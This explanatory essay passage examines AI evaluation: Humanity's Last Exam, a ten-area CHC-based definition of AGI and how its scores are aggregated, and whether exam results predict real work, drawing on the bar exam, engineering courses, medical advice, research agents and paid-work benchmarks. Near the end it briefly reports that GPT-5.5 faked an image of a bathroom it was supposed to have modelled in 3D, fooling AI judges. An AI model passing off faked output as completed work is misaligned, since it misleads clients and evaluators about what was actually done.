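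The exam also lacks a human threshold. *ReThinker* gives the average accuracy of human experts as above 90%, but Phan and colleagues report no scores for people. That figure is hard to reconcile with their audit, since an expert who disagreed with 15% of the official answers would score at most 85%. Nobody is an expert in all of the exam's hundred or so subjects, so any such figure would have to combine the scores of different specialists.

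### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, takes the opposite approach. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, is also a senior author of Humanity's Last Exam. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities this includes.

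Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, acquired knowledge and skills. His student John Horn added further abilities, such as visual processing and speed. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test results. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top, a few broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use a version in which reading and writing is a broad ability and spelling is part of a narrow one.

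Horn never accepted that the general factor was a real ability, so the combined theory leaves an old dispute unsettled. The ten-area examination does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because it tests the broad abilities separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. They refer readers to other work for the theory's limitations.

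### Ten areas and two scores

Each of the ten areas is worth 10% of the total, and 100% counts as artificial general intelligence. The paper gives results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-5 (released in 2025).

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
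| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
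| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Both models also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up claims that language models state confidently when they lack the facts. The paper's example is a request to describe Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

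In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models. The 57% figure is therefore a poor guide to 2026 systems, some of which can keep notes or earlier reasoning. Anyone scoring those systems would have to decide whether this stored material counts as long-term memory, much as ARC-AGI-3's organisers had to decide what counted as part of the learner.

### Adding up abilities

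A total out of 100 lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which testers call a compensatory rule. A machine with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth gets 90%, whichever area it fails.

There are several ways to limit compensation. If $x_j$ is the share of the available marks that a system gets in area $j$, examiners could use any of the following:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} x_j, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_j x_j, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{10} x_j\Big)^{1/10}$$

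With equal weights, the mean equals the total in the paper. The minimum depends only on the worst area. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a high score in one area can partly make up for a low score in another, but a zero in any area makes the result zero. Examiners could also set a pass mark for each area, here 80%, and count the passes.

| System | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean | Areas passed |
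|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine areas at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Nine areas at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 10% | 79% | 9 |
| Every area at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The mean ranks the machine with a missing ability above the one that is good at everything, while the minimum does the reverse. But the minimum gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 improved in seven areas. The minimum is a reasonable test of whether a system has every necessary ability, but a bad measure of progress.

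The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, shows why neither rule is fully satisfactory and why the ten separate scores are more informative than any single number. After brain surgery in 1953 he could form hardly any lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. A score of zero would badly misdescribe his intelligence, but a score of 90% would not reflect that he could not live independently, or study a textbook this week for an examination next week.

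*A Definition of AGI* lets strength in one area offset weakness in another only in scores below 100%, its threshold for AGI. Reaching 100% requires full marks in every area. A score of 90% could mean that a system is close to full marks in every area, or that it completely lacks one ability that nobody knows how to build. Engineers cannot tell from the percentage alone how much work remains.

### Disputes over the battery

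The test battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, a set of tests of different abilities whose scores are reported together, leaves out touch and physical skills. They say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. The distinction is sensible, but they don't apply it consistently. Three points, as many as for writing ability, depend on how natural a system's synthesised voice sounds and how smoothly it converses. The speed area includes moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. A blind professor would lose at least the ten points for visual processing and the four for visual working memory. She would score at most 86% and still have human-level intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who treats passing the battery as necessary for such intelligence.

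Hendrycks and colleagues also left professional expertise out of the battery because they wanted to define human-level AI rather than what they call "economy-level AI", and to avoid combining the knowledge of all educated people into a superhuman standard. But the results table contains no human scores, so it does not show how many educated adults would reach 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to give each area an equal weight of 10%, to prioritise breadth. Equal weighting is easy to understand, but the theory does not require it. It makes speed as important as reasoning, even though reasoning tests are usually more closely related to the general factor in people. Tripling one area's weight and shrinking the others equally could move GPT-5's total to as low as 44%, if the area were memory storage, or as high as 67%, if it were mathematics or reading and writing.

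Developers could train a system on the published sample items, and questions about history or popular culture favour people from certain countries. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the battery is a specification of tasks, not a fixed dataset, and that testers can supplement it with the best evaluations available. This makes the test harder to train for and lets testers replace weak items. But two teams that choose different tasks may give the same system different scores, and nobody could tell whether a score rose by five points because the system improved or because the tasks changed.

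A test may measure one thing in people and something else in machines. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on patterns in people's test scores. Ilić and Gignac tested 591 language models and did not find the four narrower factors they had predicted, so the human pattern does not necessarily apply to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues say that testing narrow abilities separately makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask a weakness. Separate tests help locate weaknesses, but they do not establish that a machine recalls a story the way a person does.

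### Performance and mechanism

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, develop this objection into a framework. They warn against the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance, which is like concluding that an aeroplane beats its wings because it flies.

They mainly criticise Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match people, so a good match is unsurprising. They also gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

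The framework uses the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which rates a system on how closely its internal structure and output correspond to those of the human mind, how general it is, and how well its performance matches people's. The ten-area battery records only performance, so it is less useful to a psychologist who wants to explain human memory, but more useful to an office manager who wants to know whether a system will remember the new format for the accounts. It is no fallacy to claim only that a machine does the tasks as well as an educated adult, but the further claim that it has "the underlying abilities that humans have" needs evidence about how it works.

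The neuropsychological evaluation of 156 models suggested that common benchmarks measure much the same thing. That criticism applies less to the ten-area battery, since GPT-5's results on it range from zero to full marks.

### Examinations without a course

Neither examination gives the learner material to study and then tests what it has learned. In the notation of the learner task, the study material $M$ is empty and there is no budget $b$. Humanity's Last Exam has a long list of domains but no human threshold $h$. *A Definition of AGI* has a threshold, but nobody has shown how many people meet it.

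Examiners could convert some of Humanity's Last Exam into a learner task by finding questions whose answers depend on a particular paper, then testing AI systems and suitably trained people before and after they read it. But Phan and colleagues deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments. Even specialists often cannot check the answers to these questions in the literature, and no amount of reading would prepare a student or a machine for them.

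The memory tasks in the ten-area battery come closer to testing whether a system can learn. A tester can tell the system a story one day and ask about it the next, or teach it a new procedure and later ask it to carry this out. In one task in the on-the-spot reasoning area, the system must also use feedback on its choices to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. These are small learner tasks, in which the system learns a story, a procedure or a rule rather than a domain such as contract law.

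GPT-5 got no marks for remembering stories, films or events over time, but full marks for understanding documents it was given. Its result on a contract law examination could therefore depend heavily on whether the examiners let it consult the textbook.

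## Examination results and performance outside the examination

People rarely take an examination for its own sake. An American law graduate takes the bar examination to become licensed to advise clients, and the state assumes that candidates who write good answers will also give good advice. Some evidence supports this assumption for people, but it may not hold for a machine.

### From a mark to a job

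The psychometrician Michael Kane treats the validity of a test as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Step | Inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From the answers to a mark | An essay on contracts deserves 7 out of 10 |
| Generalisation | From the mark to the universe score | The candidate would do about as well on another paper |
| Extrapolation | From the universe score to performance outside the test | She will draft sound contracts |
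| Decision | From expected performance to an action | The state should license her |

A perfect examination would settle scoring and generalisation, but extrapolating from its results to performance outside the examination would still need evidence. For example, a candidate could answer every possible question about contracts and still not notice that a client has left out important facts.

For people, there is some evidence that examination results are linked to performance outside the examination. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues found in 2007 that Canadian doctors with low marks for communication in a licensing examination later received more complaints. There is also reason to expect such a link more generally, because human candidates have all learned in much the same way, through lectures, reading and supervised practice. Nearly all of them can also do things that no examination tests,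 such as questioning an instruction that makes no sense or remembering what a client said a few days earlier. Candidates with high marks are probably better than average at these things too.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the untested abilities. Let $X$ be a candidate's examination score and $Z$ their untested abilities, both in standard deviations from the average human candidate. Suppose that performance at work is

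$$W = 0.4X + 0.6Z$$

If $X$ and $Z$ have a correlation of 0.5 in people, a person's expected $Z$ is half of $X$, so their expected $W$ is $0.7X$. Someone with $X = 2$ should score 1.4 at work. A machine with $X = 2$ and $Z = -2$ would score −0.4, which is worse than the average candidate. No amount of data on human candidates could reveal this problem. A machine could also do better at work than the human data predict, since it never gets tired or loses a file. The evidence for applying the human prediction to machines therefore has to come from data on machines.

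### GPT-4 and the bar examination

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use, is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4's reported score of 298 was above the pass mark in every state that uses the examination.

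Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked which test takers GPT-4 had beaten. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported, but a chart for the February exam in Illinois puts a similar score at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups, assuming that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution.

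| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile reject his conclusion. Every comparison used the same GPT-4 answers, and the dispute over percentiles does not affect whether GPT-4 passed.

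The written section probably matters most for predicting performance in legal practice, because lawyers write far more often than they answer multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 did much worse on this section, beating only about 15% of the people who passed. Even that figure is uncertain, because Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays were graded.

Martínez also doubts that the examination is a good proxy for a lawyer's competence, even in people, because it tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state. The comparison with people may also favour GPT-4, since they sit the examination without books, whereas the model had been trained on a vast amount of text.

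### University courses without the university

In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on something close to the written part of Goertzel's test, in which a robot earns a degree. They collected 5,579 questions from past examinations, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. These included between a third and two-thirds of the required courses in each of nine programmes.

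The researchers put each question to GPT-4 in eight different ways, some of which asked it to reason step by step, and took the most common answer. This answer was right for 65.8% of the questions. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 85.1% of the questions, but a student would need to know enough to recognise the right answer. The table shows how many of the sampled courses GPT-4 would pass in seven of the programmes if the pass mark were 50%, 60% or 70%.

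| Programme | Pass mark 50% | Pass mark 60% | Pass mark 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Chemistry, first year | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Life science, first year | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Data science, master's | 90% | 70% | 30% |

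With a pass mark of 60%, GPT-4 would have failed at least one sampled course in every programme, including the two online programmes not shown here. Whether these failures would have kept it from earning a degree depends on the university, because some let a good mark in one course make up for a failure in another.

GPT-4 itself marked the open answers, and on a sample that people also graded, its marks were on average about 2.75% higher than theirs. GPT-4's answers were less accurate on questions that instructors considered hard. On bachelor's questions, its accuracy fell by 38 percentage points from those rated "very easy" to those rated "very hard".

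Borges and colleagues wanted to know how easily students could cheat, so they did not need to test everything a degree requires. They left out project work and any question that could not be put in text. Planning a project over a term, working with others and repairing a failed experiment require many of the abilities employers expect from a graduate. Newer models would presumably pass more of the 50 courses, but that alone would not show whether they could do the projects.

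### Medical advice to the public

Medical examination questions usually give the candidate the relevant symptoms in a tidy paragraph. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied what happens when a member of the public has to supply the symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance.

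When the models worked alone from the written descriptions, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%.

The models clearly had medical knowledge that their users did not benefit from. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not act on a correct suggestion. A good doctor expects patients to leave things out and asks about them. Medical students practise this on wards for years, so examiners can assume that a human candidate has some skill at it. The models' results with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare.

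The study measures how well a person and a model do together, and some people would misunderstand a human doctor too. A third group who typed their symptoms to a doctor would have shown how much of the drop in performance is specific to AI models. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions.

### Two research questions without an answer key

Research is less like an examination because nobody tells the researcher when an answer is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on a computer for long periods. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe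 and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model expects.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, graphics processors for its experiments and access to the web. The agents could not look up the answers because the human papers were not yet public. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

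The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The agents' judgement was much weaker. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests and left more than half of their model credit unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults, including many that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

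This weakness does not show in an examination because the examiners have already chosen a question that has an answer. Even First Proof's research problems specified exactly what the AI systems had to prove. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. By the same calculation as for full marks on a random sample, two failures out of two rule out only success rates above about 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is unreliable even without these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, the agents' papers were far below the borderline,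 and the agents' own final reviews also rated them below acceptance. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

### Paid remote work

Benchmarks of paid work come closer to Nilsson's employment test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, music and data analysis. On average, the freelancers took 28.9 hours and charged $633 per project. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. It succeeds if human judges find that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did.

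At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error for Fable 5 would be about 5 percentage points.

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because when nearly every project fails, judges will agree on most of them by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

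The index compares Fable 5 with a specialist on every project, so a score of 15.8% also does not mean that it is a sixth as capable as a single person. The projects cover 23 categories of work. If the categories were equal in size, a freelancer who could do everything in one of them and nothing in the others would score about 4%.

Results depend heavily on the kind of work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three benchmarks as they stood in February 2026.

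| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia projects | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

GPT-5.2 matched or beat human professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, although its reasoning effort was set higher for GDPval. Anyone asking whether an examination score predicts performance at work therefore has to specify the kind of work.

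None of these benchmarks covers a whole job. In all three, the system receives one set of instructions and hands in its work without asking the client anything. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as customer service and tutoring. Bean's study suggests that good test results can be most misleading for this kind of work. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show only that workers could delegate many tasks, but would still have to plan the work and check the results.

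### When test scores and practical performance rise together

The gap between tests and work has narrowed in some areas. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixfold since the index launched, and each company's newer models have usually done better than its older ones. OpenAI's scores on the index rose from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 2.5% for GPT-5.2 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5, which leads the index, also did far better on Humanity's Last Exam than the best models of early 2025.

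Better models do not account for all of this rise. Early agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 at launch.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks based on the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. It found that AI systems had mostly improved continuously across many tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. Since workers in each field judged the output, the gains were not confined to examination questions. However, the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt.

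Experts can also underestimate machines. Before the NeurIPS experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would happen. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did. Agents have also beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is like this. If most of it is, agents could speed up AI research considerably even if they can't write a good paper.

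An examination score may therefore rank machines correctly while misrepresenting how they compare with people. In the simple model of performance at work, a new generation of machines might raise both $X$ and $Z$. Higher scores would then go with better work, but a machine could match a human's score and still be much worse at the job.

The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the AI judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. The adjustment failed for newer models, even though both groups were machines. The AI judge passed far too much of their work, giving GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when human judges gave it 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it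 was supposed to have modelled in 3D. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model, which AI judges often cannot do reliably.

### Ng's test at work

Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test uses a job instead of a written examination. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposes giving the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. A machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

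This test is a version of the learner task. The training is the study material $M$, the days available are part of the budget $b$, the calls are the items, and the skilled human sets the threshold $h$. Unlike a written examination, the test includes much of what the medical study and the NeurIPS experiments found lacking. The candidate has to get information from callers who explain themselves badly and change its approach when the judge criticises it.

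Ng's short proposal leaves important details open, including who counts as a "skilled human". This could be an operator with ten years' experience or a capable professional who is new to call centres. A newcomer given the same training as the machine is the better comparison for judging how well the machine learns, while an experienced operator is the better comparison for deciding whether it could replace one.

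The judge also needs many calls. Suppose the human resolves 80% of calls and the machine 70%. With 100 calls each, the typical error in the difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so the judge could easily miss a real gap of 10. With 400 calls each, the error falls to about 3 points, but at 50 calls a day this would take eight working days. The judge should also assign calls at random, so neither candidate gets more of the difficult ones.

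In Kane's terms, Ng's test makes extrapolation much easier because the candidate does the actual work, but it makes generalisation harder. A three-hour paper can include questions from every part of contract law, whereas a week in a call centre covers only one job and the problems callers happen to have that week. To support a claim about knowledge work in general, judges would have to repeat the test in many jobs, with new training each time.
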